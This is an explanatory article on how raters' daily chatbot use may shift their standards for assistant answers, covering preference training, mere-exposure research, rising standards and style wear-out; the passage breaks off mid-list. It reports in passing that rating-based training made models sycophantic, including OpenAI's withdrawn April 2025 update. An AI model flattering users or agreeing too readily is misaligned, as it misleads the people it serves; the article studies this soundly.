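# How habitual chatbot use shapes raters' standards for a good assistant response

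## What raters judge and how current assistants usually answer

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models, programs that learn to predict text from large amounts of writing. This alone does not give a model a consistent way of answering questions. Companies develop one in later stages of training, drawing much of it from the judgments of people who read the model's answers. A rater is anyone whose judgments are used to train or rank a model. Raters include paid annotators, volunteers who vote on public comparison sites, and ordinary users who press the thumbs-up button under a reply.

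Most raters now use assistants themselves, so they already have a sense of how an assistant's answer usually looks. This habit may change what they count as a good answer, which would matter to anyone who trains or ranks models. How much it would matter depends on how the ratings are used.

### From a rater's choice to a model's behaviour

In the most common setup, a rater sees one prompt and two answers and picks the better answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these choices to train the assistant. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that raters compare answers because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, and because nobody can write down a formula for everything people want from an answer.

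A company gathers a large number of these picks and trains a second model on them. This reward model takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward, which comes out higher for the sort of answer that raters picked. Then the assistant goes back into training. It produces answers to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more probable. No rater needs to read those answers, because the reward model now stands in for the raters, even on prompts that none of them ever saw. (Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the assistant directly on the pairs. The picks steer the result either way.)

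The link between picks and rewards is usually a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards of the two answers, and $P$ is the probability that a rater picks A. Suppose A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1. Then $P = e^2 / (e^2 + e^1)$, which is about 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73, so the formula predicts that 73 raters in 100 will pick A. If 90 in 100 actually do, training widens the gap between the two rewards to about 2.2, at which the formula gives 90%. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on the training of a family of reasoning models, fits its reward model with this formula and treats the score as a proxy for quality.

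Adding 3 to both rewards, making them 5 and 4, leaves the probability at 0.73. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so even many comparisons don't show whether either answer was good. Lambert makes the practical point that the chosen answer is often not correct, just better than the alternative.

The arithmetic also shows how a habit could get into a model. Suppose raters come to prefer bulleted answers to plain ones by half a point of reward, whatever the answers contain. When two answers have the same content, the bulleted one will then win 62% of the time instead of 50%. A reward model fitted to those votes will score bulleted answers higher on other prompts too, and an assistant trained with it will use more bullets, although nobody decided that it should. A change in raters' mood that raises or lowers every answer's score by the same amount does not affect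 which answers they pick.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that training a model on raters' judgments made its answers longer and more sycophantic, meaning more flattering and too ready to agree. They further trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on ratings from PRISM, an earlier study in which 1,500 people from 75 countries scored answers from 21 models. Those 21 models had been instructed to stay under 50 words, which should have kept length from affecting the ratings. Even so, the retrained versions opened conversations with answers of about 355 characters, against 306 for the original, and scored half a point higher for sycophancy on a ten-point scale.

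### Relative and absolute verdicts

Choosing between two answers is a relative judgment. The rater only compares them with each other and doesn't need a standard for how good an answer should be. An absolute judgment, such as marking a single reply as bad, does depend on a standard the rater has in mind. Relative judgments are usually easier to make. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann et al., 2025) points out that it is simpler to say which of two answers is friendlier than to give each a friendliness score that stays consistent across many answers.

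Paid comparisons produce mostly relative verdicts. A developer contracts with a data company, the two agree on long written instructions, and annotators then compare pairs of answers. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000, small for the industry, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. The form may offer a range of choices from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers commonly reduce these to a win or loss before training. They can also start with absolute scores and pair a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring answer to the same prompt. This turns the scores into relative verdicts and discards any information they contained about the general level of quality.

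Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, is a public website where anyone can write a prompt, receive answers from two unnamed models and vote on them, without pay. The site reveals the models' names after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes count towards the official ranking only if the models were anonymous at the time, and the site computes the ranking with an extended version of the Bradley–Terry statistical model. The company also shares some of the feedback with developers, according to Arena's *How It Works*.

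The site has also collected absolute verdicts, through a "both are bad" button. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied votes from a period in 2023 and 2024 when voters could choose A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. In their account, each voter has an acceptance threshold, the quality an answer must reach before that person accepts it. If neither answer reaches the threshold, the voter rejects both, and otherwise the better answer wins. For example, a voter who would give the two answers 6 and 5 out of 10 picks the first if their threshold is 4. If their threshold is 7, they press "both are bad", and the vote doesn't record that they thought the first answer was better.

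A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is an absolute verdict, because the user sees one answer and can compare it only with memory and expectation. These clicks can be used directly in training. OpenAI used thumbs data from ChatGPT as an additional reward signal in an April 2025 update, which it soon withdrew because the model had become sycophantic. OpenAI's assessment was that the new signal, combined with other changes, may have contributed. The company also tests candidate models on a small share of users before release. It looks at thumbs, side-by-side choices and how much people use the model, so both absolute and relative verdicts inform the decision to release.

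### The assistant conventions

What raters mostly see, when they judge, is a recognisable kind of text. Suppose someone asks whether it is all right to freeze cooked rice. A typical assistant answer might run like this:

> Great question! Yes, you can absolutely freeze cooked rice. Here's how to do it safely:
>
> **Freezing**
>
> - **Cool it quickly:** Spread the rice on a tray and freeze it within an hour.
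> - **Pack it flat:** Use sealed bags, pressed thin, so it thaws evenly.
> - **Use it within a month:** The texture gets worse after that.
>
> **Reheating**
>
> - **Heat it through:** Make sure the rice is steaming all the way to the middle.
> - **Reheat only once:** Throw away any leftovers.
>
> Keep in mind that storage times can vary depending on your freezer. Would you like some ideas for using up frozen rice?

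A plain answer with the same advice could be:

> Yes. Spread the rice on a tray to cool and freeze it within an hour, in sealed bags pressed thin so it thaws evenly. Use it within a month or so, since the texture gets worse after that and freezers vary. Reheat it only once, until it steams all the way through, and throw away any leftovers.

The assistant version takes about a hundred words and the plain one about sixty. The extra words go on praise for the question, headings, bold labels, a hedge in its own sentence and an offer to continue. These habits, along with length and an upbeat tone, are the assistant conventions. The conventions also include standard refusals, in which the assistant apologises, says it can't help, gives a short reason and suggests something milder. Not all of this is padding, since someone in the middle of cooking may well want the list.

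Assistants follow the conventions to different degrees. Findeis and colleagues show several models' explanations of what HTTP stands for. All are correct, but GPT-5.5's is very short, while those from the Claude and Mistral models use more bold type and emoji.

Part of the style comes from earlier rounds of rating. Lambert prints two answers to one question from Tülu 3, an open model, before and after preference training. The earlier answer is four paragraphs of prose. The later one gives similar information in a numbered list with bold labels, then adds a bulleted section on applications and a numbered one on challenges. It is much longer, even though the developers used a version of the training that tries to control length. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) had already reported that RLHF often makes a model's outputs longer. Lambert's explanation is that a long answer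 can feel more thorough and trustworthy to someone who is judging quickly. Votes on Arena tend to go to the longer and more heavily formatted answer, but they don't show why.

Written guidelines also influence raters' choices. Developers and data companies agree on detailed instructions that set priorities and cover corner cases, so a rater who prefers a polite refusal to a risky answer may be following the developer's rule rather than personal taste. This complicates any argument about habit, because a rule can produce the same pattern of choices as a preference.

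Models also pick up style from other models. Many teams collect no human judgments of their own and instead use judgments from an existing AI model, or a reward model that someone else trained. Even when the judgments are human, the reward model may be built from an existing assistant. The one in *Nemotron-Cascade* began as Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a finished chat model. A convention that earlier raters approved can therefore reach a new assistant without any new rater approving it.

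### Raters as chatbot users

Many of the people who first rated chatbot answers in large numbers had hardly used a chatbot, but that is no longer true. The Pew Research Center (2026) found in February 2026 that about half of American adults use AI chatbots and 24% use them daily. *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* (Edelman, 2026) reports polling by the research group Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos, in which the share who use AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March to 19% in August. Pew's February figure for daily use is already higher than Epoch's August figure, so the two surveys plainly do not measure quite the same thing, and the exact level of use is uncertain.

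Raters use chatbots more than the public does. PRISM recruited its raters through Prolific, a platform where researchers find paid participants. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, found that about 63% of Prolific workers in the United States, Britain and Canada use ChatGPT at least weekly. Among the PRISM raters who came back for the study by Kirk and colleagues, the share using language models daily had grown sixfold in two years, to about 32%. Arena voters and people who press thumbs buttons are using a chatbot when they judge it. Neither Pew nor Sehgal and colleagues surveyed professional annotators at data companies as a group, but it would be surprising if these annotators used assistants less than the average adult.

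A rater's exposure is all the assistant-written text they have read, including in emails, articles and search results, so chatbot use is only part of it. Heavy use also doesn't mean that raters have a chatbot do their judging for them. Sehgal and colleagues matched 712,930 Prolific submissions with the ChatGPT histories of the 408 weekly users who had made them, and found that ChatGPT had helped with only 1%. If assistants influence ratings on a large scale, they probably do it by changing what raters expect.

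Raters' choices helped shape how assistants write. People then read a great deal of that writing, and those readers become the raters for the next models. There are three main views of how this reading affects their standards. One is that people come to see the form of answer they read every day as the form a good answer should take. Another is that daily use makes raters harsher, because good answers raise their expectations, or weary, because the same style becomes irritating. A third is that habit may have little effect, and that raters favour headings, lists and careful hedges because these help them find and use what they asked for.

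## The view that familiarity turns the usual answer into the standard

One explanation for raters' choices is that people approve of the assistant conventions because they have read so many answers that follow them. The argument begins with the mere-exposure effect, the tendency to like something more after repeated contact, even when the contact brought no benefit. Repetition also makes answers easier to read. Someone who has read a thousand answers with bold labels and bullets knows where to look in the next one, and may credit the answer for that ease. Over time, readers also form a general idea of what an assistant's answer looks like. Raters compare new answers with this idea, usually without noticing, and an answer that doesn't fit seems flawed.

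The two answers about freezing rice give the same advice, but the plain one might look unfinished to a daily chatbot user. Someone used to the standard form of refusal might mistake a one-line refusal for a malfunction. A confident answer about a headache might seem careless without the usual advice to see a doctor. The rater may have no opinion about bullets or apologies, and would probably say they chose an answer because it was clearer or more complete.

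Psychologists have tested most of the steps in this argument, but nearly always one at a time and with materials much simpler than a chatbot's answer.

### Repeated contact and liking

The classic experiments are in Zajonc's *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (1968). In one, he showed 72 people invented seven-letter words, such as "nansoma" and "zabulon". Each person saw two of the words once, two twice, and other pairs 5, 10 and 25 times, for about two seconds each time, and repeated each word aloud. They did not see two more words until the end. Zajonc then told them that the words were Turkish adjectives and asked them to guess how good or bad each meaning was, from 0 to 6. He varied which words appeared most often from person to person, so that a pleasant-sounding word could not be mistaken for an effect of repetition.

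People guessed that the words they had seen more often had more favorable meanings. Zajonc repeated the experiment with characters that resembled Chinese writing, which people looked at in silence. He then used yearbook photographs of men and asked viewers how much they might like each man. The averages below are on the same scale, where 3 is neutral.

| Items | Never seen before | Seen 25 times | Items that rated higher after more showings |
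|---|---|---|---|
| Invented words | 2.56 | 3.61 | 12 of 12 |
| Chinese-like characters | 2.67 | 3.78 | 11 of 12 |
| Photographs of men | 2.79 | 3.61 | 9 of 12 |

Zajonc suspected that anything new causes slight alarm, which fades if nothing bad follows. To test this, he measured how well people's skin conducted electricity, which rises with arousal, while they looked at the invented words. The response to a word shrank over its first seven or eight showings and then levelled off. If readers react to text in the same way, an answer in an unfamiliar form starts at a small disadvantage regardless of its content.

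Outside the laboratory, it is harder to tell cause from effect. Zajonc found that people's favourite flowers tended to be those whose names appeared most often in print. He remarked that growers may plant many roses because people like them, or people may like roses because there are so many. It is similarly hard to tell whether raters prefer the assistant conventions because they are familiar, since raters' past choices are one reason the conventions are so common.

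*Exposure and Affect* (Bornstein, 1989) combined the experiments of the two decades after Zajonc's. The average correlation between exposure and liking was 0.26, which psychologists count as a moderate effect. Roughly, someone who has met an item repeatedly will like it more than someone who has not about 65 times in 100, where chance would give 50. The effect was stronger when the items were complex, when different items were mixed together rather than one shown many times in a row, when showings were brief, and when there was a delay before the rating. It was weaker when people recognised what they had seen.

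### Ease mistaken for quality

Processing fluency, the ease with which someone reads or recognises a thing, is one possible reason why repetition increases liking. Practice makes reading easier. People notice this ease but not always its source, and they may mistake it for a merit of the text.

Zajonc's own data contain a hint of this. He asked 22 students how easy the invented words were to pronounce at first sight, and the easier words also tended to have better ratings, with a correlation of 0.46. This worried him because the people who saw a word 25 times had also practised saying it 25 times, and it was one reason he moved on to characters that nobody could pronounce. The effect still appeared, though he conceded that the characters too may have become easier to recognise. In later work he held that fluency could not explain the mere-exposure effect, but other psychologists give it a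 larger role.

A numbered list of cooking steps may be easy for anyone to follow, including someone who has never used a chatbot. The familiarity argument concerns only the extra ease that comes from having read many such lists. A rater feels both kinds of ease at once and has no obvious way of telling how much comes from the list itself and how much from practice.

### From familiar items to a familiar form

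Zajonc's subjects rated the same words they had already seen, but chatbot users rarely read the same answer twice. They read answers about rice, tax and holidays that are alike only in form, so the argument works only if seeing some answers can make people like new ones in the same form.

Gordon and Holyoak (1983), in *Implicit Learning and Generalization of the "Mere Exposure" Effect*, found that seeing examples of a pattern can make people prefer new examples that follow it. They wrote a small set of rules, an artificial grammar, for ordering letters, which allowed XXRR, for example, but not XMRX. In one version of the experiment, 36 students looked at 16 permitted strings several times each, without being told that any rules existed. They then rated how much they liked 24 new strings, half of which followed the rules, on a scale from 1 to 7. The permitted strings averaged 4.29 and the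 forbidden ones 3.89. Another 46 students, who had memorised the original strings and knew that there was a rule, gave averages of 4.52 and 4.03. A control group of 22 students who had studied nothing showed no reliable preference (3.54 for permitted strings and 3.67 for forbidden ones), so the permitted strings were not more likeable to begin with.

In their second experiment, Gordon and Holyoak made random patterns of blue and orange squares, then produced variants of each by switching the colours of a few squares. People who saw only the variants later liked the original pattern as much as people who had looked at it 20 or 40 times. Liking fell steadily as new patterns departed further from the original. People had apparently worked out the typical case from its variants without being told to. A chatbot user could form an idea of the typical assistant answer in the same way, without ever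 having read one that matched it exactly.

The first experiment gives less support to the claim that an unusual answer comes to look defective. Students who had studied permitted strings rated forbidden ones 3.89 or 4.03, compared with 3.67 in the control group. Exposure raised the ratings of both kinds, but it raised those of permitted strings more. That gap is enough to support a claim about how raters compare answers, but it gives no reason to expect more thumbs-down clicks on answers in an unusual form.

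Judgments of grammar come closer to absolute verdicts, since a person who calls a sentence ungrammatical is comparing it to a standard. Barbara Luka and Lawrence Barsalou studied these judgments in *The Role of Sentence Priming on the Implicit Memory of Syntactic Structures* (1998) and in a fuller set of experiments published in 2005. After reading a set of sentences, people gave somewhat higher acceptability ratings to sentences with the same structures, even when the words were new. Linguists have similarly noticed that some sentences that at first seem ungrammatical, such as "Who does John wonder whether Mary likes?", begin to sound acceptable after a reader has seen several of the same type. In *The Relationship between Syntactic Satiation and Syntactic Priming* (2017), Do and Kaiser investigated whether the same process makes a recently used structure easier to read the next time.

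So exposure can change what people accept as well as what they like. But these experiments showed only that people learned to accept an odd construction, not that they stopped accepting ordinary ones. Raters have read plain prose in letters, newspapers and emails all their lives. For it to look wrong in a chat window, they must hold a separate standard for assistants, much as a reader expects different things of a recipe and a novel. That is plausible, but it is an extra assumption that experiments with letter strings and single sentences cannot test.

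### How far the laboratory resembles months of chatbot use

Zajonc's subjects saw an item at most 25 times, for two seconds each time. Someone who reads ten chatbot answers a day passes 25 on the third day and reaches 3,650 in a year. In Zajonc's experiments, liking grew with the logarithm of the number of showings, so each doubling added about the same amount. If that held indefinitely, the second year of daily use would add only as much liking as the step from the first answer to the second. Zajonc doubted that it did, and thought the effect might be absent or too small to detect for very familiar things. Other researchers had found no effect with common English words, and he argued that ten more encounters could hardly matter for a word that people had met perhaps a thousand times.

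Further exposure may even reduce liking. Montoya, Horton and colleagues (2017), in *A re-examination of the mere exposure effect*, fitted curves to the results of many experiments and found that liking typically rises and then declines. Whether liking levels off or declines, familiarity should affect newcomers most. Raters who first used chatbots in 2023 would have changed quickly then, and a company that compared its experienced annotators today might find little difference between them.

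Chatbot answers also have consequences, which the laboratory items did not. Zajonc chose meaningless words and strangers' faces so that only repetition could affect people's attitudes, and he expected rewards and punishments to have effects of their own. If a bulleted answer gets someone's printer working and the person then comes to like bullets, the cause is partly the reward of a working printer. A plain-prose answer that fixed the printer might have made them like plain prose just as much. Confident, tidy answers that turn out wrong could teach a reader to distrust tidiness.

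Two details in Gordon and Holyoak's footnotes are also reasons not to apply the results directly to rating work. In pilot studies, the effect with coloured squares disappeared when people rated more than about ten patterns, whereas annotators may judge answers for hours. A preliminary study that used a single basic pattern also found no effect, so the researchers switched to two. Chatbot answers vary a lot in content but less in form, and it isn't clear which kind of variety matters for the effect.

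The mere-exposure effect is also weaker when people recognise the item, and most regular users recognise a chatbot's manner at once. The laboratory evidence makes it likely that familiarity shifts new users' tastes towards chatbots' conventions, but we can't tell from it how strong the effect is after a year. A few researchers have since tested repeated exposure to chatbots directly.

### Assistant style outside the chat window

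People can read a lot of AI-written text without opening a chatbot. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran an AI detector over a random sample of 10,000 English-language webpages from July 2026. One page in ten showed significant signs of AI authorship, as did more than a third of the pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The detector's mistakes are probably too few to matter here, since it flagged only about 1% of .com pages from January 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The figure for recent pages is less certain because, according to Pew Research Center, which published the study, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and these are not a random sample of the web.

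Some of the assistants' verbal habits have also become more common. Bestvater and colleagues found that em dashes appeared about twice as often in pages from 2026 as in pages from 2023. Words that AI models use especially often, such as "delve" and "testament", had more than doubled, and sentences of the type "it's not just X, it's Y" had nearly tripled, though they remained rare. The researchers did not count headings, bullets or hedges, so it is only a guess that these more visible conventions have spread at the same rate. Even so, a rater who never uses a chatbot has probably read plenty of chatbot prose, which makes it hard to find an unexposed group for comparison.

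Human writing may also be becoming less varied. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, later published in *Nature Human Behaviour* (August 2026), Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) studied more than 880,000 texts. They scored each text for the complexity of its writing and tracked how much the scores varied within each month in Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts. The variation fell in all three after ChatGPT's release, although the abstracts had been growing more alike for years before that. In the stories and abstracts, but not the news articles, a larger share of AI-written text in one month also predicted less variation some months later.

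The researchers then tested the mechanism by having three language models polish 1,000 stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. The meaning hardly changed, but the variation usually shrank, and it fell by half when Llama 3 rephrased the stories. AI editing can therefore make a body of text more uniform. It is still unclear whether people who write without help now write differently, because recent Reddit stories and abstracts include an unknown amount of text that a model wrote or revised.

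Writers' opinions of the result are more relevant to their standards. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, as they wished. About half of the 55 used it sparingly or not at all, and their essays resembled those of people without access. The others had it write much of the text. Their essays contained half as many pronouns as the unaided ones, and the share that were neutral on the question was 69% higher. These writers said their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied with them as the unaided writers were with theirs.

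This roughly fits the familiarity view, since people noticed that something had been lost and accepted the essay anyway. But the heavy users chose to be heavy users, so they may have cared less about the essay from the start. Someone who wants to finish a paid task can also be satisfied with prose they would never praise. In another experiment, *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), people wrote their own responses after seeing an AI suggestion. Their texts were closer to the suggestion in wording, structure and sentiment than those of people who saw none, and a complete answer influenced them more than an outline.

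The best evidence that a chatbot's influence continues after its help ends comes from speech. In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, Yakura and colleagues (2024) analysed transcripts of 824,634 podcast episodes, selecting ones in which people talked without a script. They have since extended that version of the study to April 2026. Words that ChatGPT uses unusually often, including "delve", "boast" and "meticulous", became more frequent soon after its release, while comparable words that it doesn't favour did not show the same jump.

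Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people chatted briefly with a bot that used particular words for things. After a distracting task, people used the bot's words 36 percentage points more often. When they had to choose between the bot's word and an alternative, they chose the bot's 63% of the time. Only 15 of them had noticed anything about its vocabulary. Choosing between two words is a small comparative judgment, and the split is about as wide as the one that spread bullets in the earlier example. But choosing a word one has just heard is very different from judging a whole answer, and nobody knows whether people would prefer the bot's layout in the same way.

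Speakers' use of "delve" rose after ChatGPT came out, but it fell below its level before ChatGPT after journalists and social media users began to mention the word as a sign of AI writing. OpenAI's later models also used it less, so speakers may not have been avoiding it on purpose. If they were, familiarity helps a convention only while people don't associate it with machines. In that case, bulleted lists might keep their advantage because people used them long before chatbots, but "Great question!" might lose its advantage.

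### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

People who think users grow attached to a familiar style often cite the reaction to GPT-5. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released the model and removed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model for over a year, from the menu. Many users protested on Reddit and X that GPT-5's answers were short and cold, and some wrote as if they had lost a friend. Within about a day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to restore GPT-4o for paying subscribers, and the company did so within days. The following week it announced that it was making GPT-5 warmer, with small touches such as "Good question".

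The GPT-5 case fits the familiarity view quite well. GPT-5 was the stronger model on most tests, and many of the complaints were about its manner. OpenAI then restored a familiar convention in the model.

But the protesters were a self-selected group. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time, and those who didn't mind or preferred the change had little reason to post. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. That figure understates users' attachment to the model, because only paying subscribers could choose it. The protests also had causes unrelated to style. OpenAI had removed the old model without warning, and a fault in the system that assigns questions to different versions of GPT-5 made the new model seem less capable on its first day. Users also knew which model they were using, unlike voters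 on Arena.

Some users may also have missed something valuable. According to OpenAI, some of those who asked for GPT-4o back wanted its warmth and conversational style, and some relied on it for creative work. A novelist who has tried both models and writes better with the old one has a good reason to want it back. Someone who found comfort in its warmth may have had a good reason too, although OpenAI had already had to correct the model for sycophancy that April. These people learned what GPT-4o was good for through long use, so their familiarity with it doesn't show that their preference was only a habit.

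## The view that daily use makes raters harder to please

Many people who use assistants every day complain about them, which is not what we would expect if familiarity bred approval. Chen and colleagues note that users have accused almost every popular model of getting worse, for example by becoming lazy or refusing more often. Sometimes the company had changed the model. But people can also become harder to please while a model stays the same, either because better answers raise the standard they apply to every answer (rising standards) or because they tire of the assistant's mannerisms (wear-out).

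Either would make users less happy, but they would have different effects on training because only wear-out gives raters a reason to pick a different answer from a pair.

### How better answers raise the bar

In *Adaptation-Level Theory* (1964), the psychologist Harry Helson argued that people judge a thing against a reference point, the adaptation level, set by their past experience of similar things. A ten-kilo suitcase feels light to someone who has carried thirty-kilo ones all day. If the things people encounter get better, the level rises, and something that hasn't changed seems worse.

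Suppose a user has read 100 chatbot answers worth 5 out of 10, and that the adaptation level is a simple average of their scores (Helson's formula gave some experiences more weight than others). The level is 5, so an answer worth 6 seems good. The user then switches to a better model and reads 100 answers worth 8. The level is now 6.5, so an answer worth 6 seems slightly poor. One more answer, even a perfect one, would raise the average by less than 0.02. For this reason Chen and colleagues, who apply the theory to chatbots, expected voters to become harsher slowly, over many encounters, rather than immediately after seeing a strong model.

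In 1971 the psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell described a "hedonic treadmill," in which each improvement raises people's standards, so people end up about as satisfied as they were before. If chatbot raters respond this way, developers could improve their models for years without getting many more thumbs-up clicks.

Richard Oliver's expectation-confirmation theory (1980), from marketing research, also explains satisfaction by a comparison, in this case between how customers expect a product to perform and how it actually performs. Falling short of expectations affects people more than exceeding them by the same amount. Since expectations can come from advertising as well as experience, someone who has read excited reports about a new model could be disappointed by its first answer.

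The two theories differ on which experiences shape a person's standards. Researchers who applied Oliver's theory to software usually measured what people expected of the particular system they were using. Helson's reference point covers everything of the same kind, so using Claude could make someone stricter about ChatGPT. Arena's voters don't know which models they are judging, so they can compare responses only with a general idea of how good an assistant should be. People who start voting later should therefore be stricter from their first vote if they have already used better assistants elsewhere.

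### Why a higher bar can leave rankings alone

Chen and colleagues write the acceptance threshold as $r$. If a voter thinks the two answers have qualities $q_a$ and $q_b$, the voter rejects both when

$$\max(q_a, q_b) < r$$

and otherwise picks the better one. Suppose models A and B answer four questions, and a voter's threshold rises from 5 to 6.5, as in the example of the user who switched models.

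| Question | Quality of A's answer | Quality of B's answer | Vote when r = 5 | Vote when r = 6.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | A | A |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | A | A |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | A | Both are bad |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | A | Both are bad |

The voter now rejects half the pairs but still picks A whenever they choose a winner. A company that tracked only the rejections might conclude that both models had got worse, while a ranking based only on wins would stay the same.

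A's share of wins is the same at both thresholds in this example because A gives the better answer to every question. If we add a fifth question on which A scores 4 and B scores 6, A wins four votes out of five with the lower threshold. With the higher one, the voter also rejects both answers to the fifth question, and A wins both of the remaining votes. A's share of wins rises from 80% to 100%, although neither model has changed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their formula does not guarantee a stable ranking, but they expect one because relative verdicts don't depend on a remembered standard. A developer who discards the rejected pairs before training will still be left with a larger share of questions that models already answer well.

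Closer reading would also produce more rejections. An experienced user may spot an invented reference or a missing step that they would once have overlooked. If this takes 1.5 points off every answer in the table, a voter whose threshold is still 5 will reject both answers to questions 3 and 4, just as if the threshold had risen to 6.5. We can't tell from the votes which of these happened, and Chen and colleagues call the voter pickier in both cases. The difference is important to a developer because a rater who notices more real errors has become a better judge, while one who is just used to better answers may reject some that would have been good enough.

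Closer reading may also lower some scores more than others. If only A's answer contains the invented reference, the voter may switch to B. The same could happen if a rater came to dislike a stylistic habit that appears in only one of the answers.

### How a style wears out

Wear-out could occur even if models never improved. The usual explanation is the two-factor account that the psychologist Daniel Berlyne proposed in 1970. *Liking and Memory for Musical Stimuli as a Function of Exposure* (Szpunar, Schellenberg and Pliner, 2004) presents this account as two competing processes, the reassurance that Zajonc described and boredom, which grows with repetition. Liking increases while the reassurance outweighs the boredom, and then it falls.

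Suppose reassurance adds one point of liking each time the number of answers read doubles, and boredom subtracts a tenth of a point for each answer read. Liking is 2.2 after 8 answers and 2.4 after 16. It drops to 1.8 after 32, and after 64 the reader likes the style slightly less than at the beginning. These numbers are invented, but liking will eventually follow an upside-down U whenever the gains from reassurance slow down while boredom keeps growing at the same rate.

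Montoya and colleagues analyzed 268 curves from 81 articles. They found this rise and fall for things people saw but not for things they heard, and for showings of under ten seconds or over a minute. It appeared whether the experimenters repeated one item many times in a row or mixed several together. It is less clear when the fall begins. Szpunar and colleagues point out that people tired of an item after a few showings in some experiments but showed no sign of tiring after 80 in others. In one set of experiments from 1972, people liked reproductions of artworks more over the first five showings and then steadily less. The same researchers found no decline with photographs of men or with nonsense syllables.

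Attention may explain part of this. Szpunar and colleagues played music to students, some of whom concentrated on it while others followed a spoken story in the other ear. Those following the story liked a piece more the more often it had played. Those who concentrated on recordings of real music liked a piece more at first, then less as it was repeated. Their liking did not fall for simple sequences of piano notes, even after they had concentrated on them 64 times. If reading is similar, annotators who study answers closely for hours might tire of the assistant conventions before people who skim AI-written webpages do.

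*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that is closer to ordinary chatbot use than repeated music is. The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model. They had adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions cold and formal and others warm, humorous and eager to build a relationship. People talked with their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and after each conversation they rated it from 0 to 100.

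At the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19, so only about half of the change came from people tiring of the warm versions. The other half came from people getting used to a manner they had disliked at first, which supports the familiarity view.

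People did not tire of everything. They found warm and cold versions about equally helpful, and this did not reliably change over the month. They preferred moderate warmth to extreme warmth. If the same holds for other assistant conventions, people might tire of "Great question!" sooner than of a numbered list that helps them follow a recipe. However, the trial tested only warmth, and the warmest versions went well beyond the usual upbeat tone by making jokes and claiming to have feelings.

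People stayed attached to the chatbot even as they enjoyed it less. They reported more sadness at ending their conversations as the month went on. The increase was steeper with the warm versions, though it came mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. A company that takes frequent use as a sign of approval could therefore miss the drop in enjoyment.

### The argument over AI prose in July 2026

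By mid-2026 heavy users were complaining about Claude's prose in particular. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz collected some of their posts in *AI #176 Part 1* (July 2026), an issue of his newsletter. One, by Nabeel Qureshi, consisted almost entirely of stock phrases people had come to recognise, such as "Fair hit" and "That's doing real work".

An OpenAI employee who posts as roon suggested that models' mannerisms have begun to annoy people because they use the models so much, and that there is little wrong with the writing itself, which was no better in the past. In roon's view, a model that talks to someone all day would need a far more varied way of speaking than any human has. As evidence, roon said that nobody had hated Claude's style six months earlier, when people preferred it to ChatGPT's, and that the complaints started once everyone in the computer industry was using it heavily. Daniel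 Eth, who works on AI safety, agreed that devices like em dashes and groups of three are fine in principle but become annoying through constant use.

The policy writer Dean Ball argues that if you could show a typical recent AI text to yourself five years ago and say that your future teenage child had written it, you would be delighted. He thinks "slop", the usual insult for AI writing, refers to writing that is common rather than bad.

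Chase Brower replied that roon was completely wrong. Brower talks to certain people much more than to Claude and doesn't find their mannerisms annoying, but finds models' prose extremely repetitive and usually bad. Another poster, janus, questioned roon's evidence because Claude's style had changed in those six months, though the earlier style was no less annoying. Mowshowitz mostly sided with Brower, but thought Claude's verbal tics are fine in small amounts and agreed with Ball that the writing takes skill.

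The irritation that roon and Brower describe probably requires both a narrow style and a lot of reading. Brower's friends presumably have favourite phrases too, but they also vary what they say and notice when they are repeating themselves. The narrowness is a real fault, but someone reading their first Claude answer can't know that the next fifty will use the same turns of phrase. Mowshowitz, who tells of an old friend recommending an article as great without realising that an AI wrote it, thinks most people like AI writing well enough, and like it less as they read more of it.

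We should then expect newcomers to be fairly happy with AI prose, and there is some evidence for this. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), people read pairs of texts, one by a human and one by an AI, and found the human text easier to read only about 30% of the time. They also tended to assume the more readable text was the human one.

More recent models may really be harder to read. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, collected conversations, coding sessions and essays from nine leading models and five small open ones. They counted features that earlier research had linked to slow or difficult reading, such as:

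- nouns turned into verbs ("calendar it")
- long strings of nouns ("horror movie soundtrack generator")
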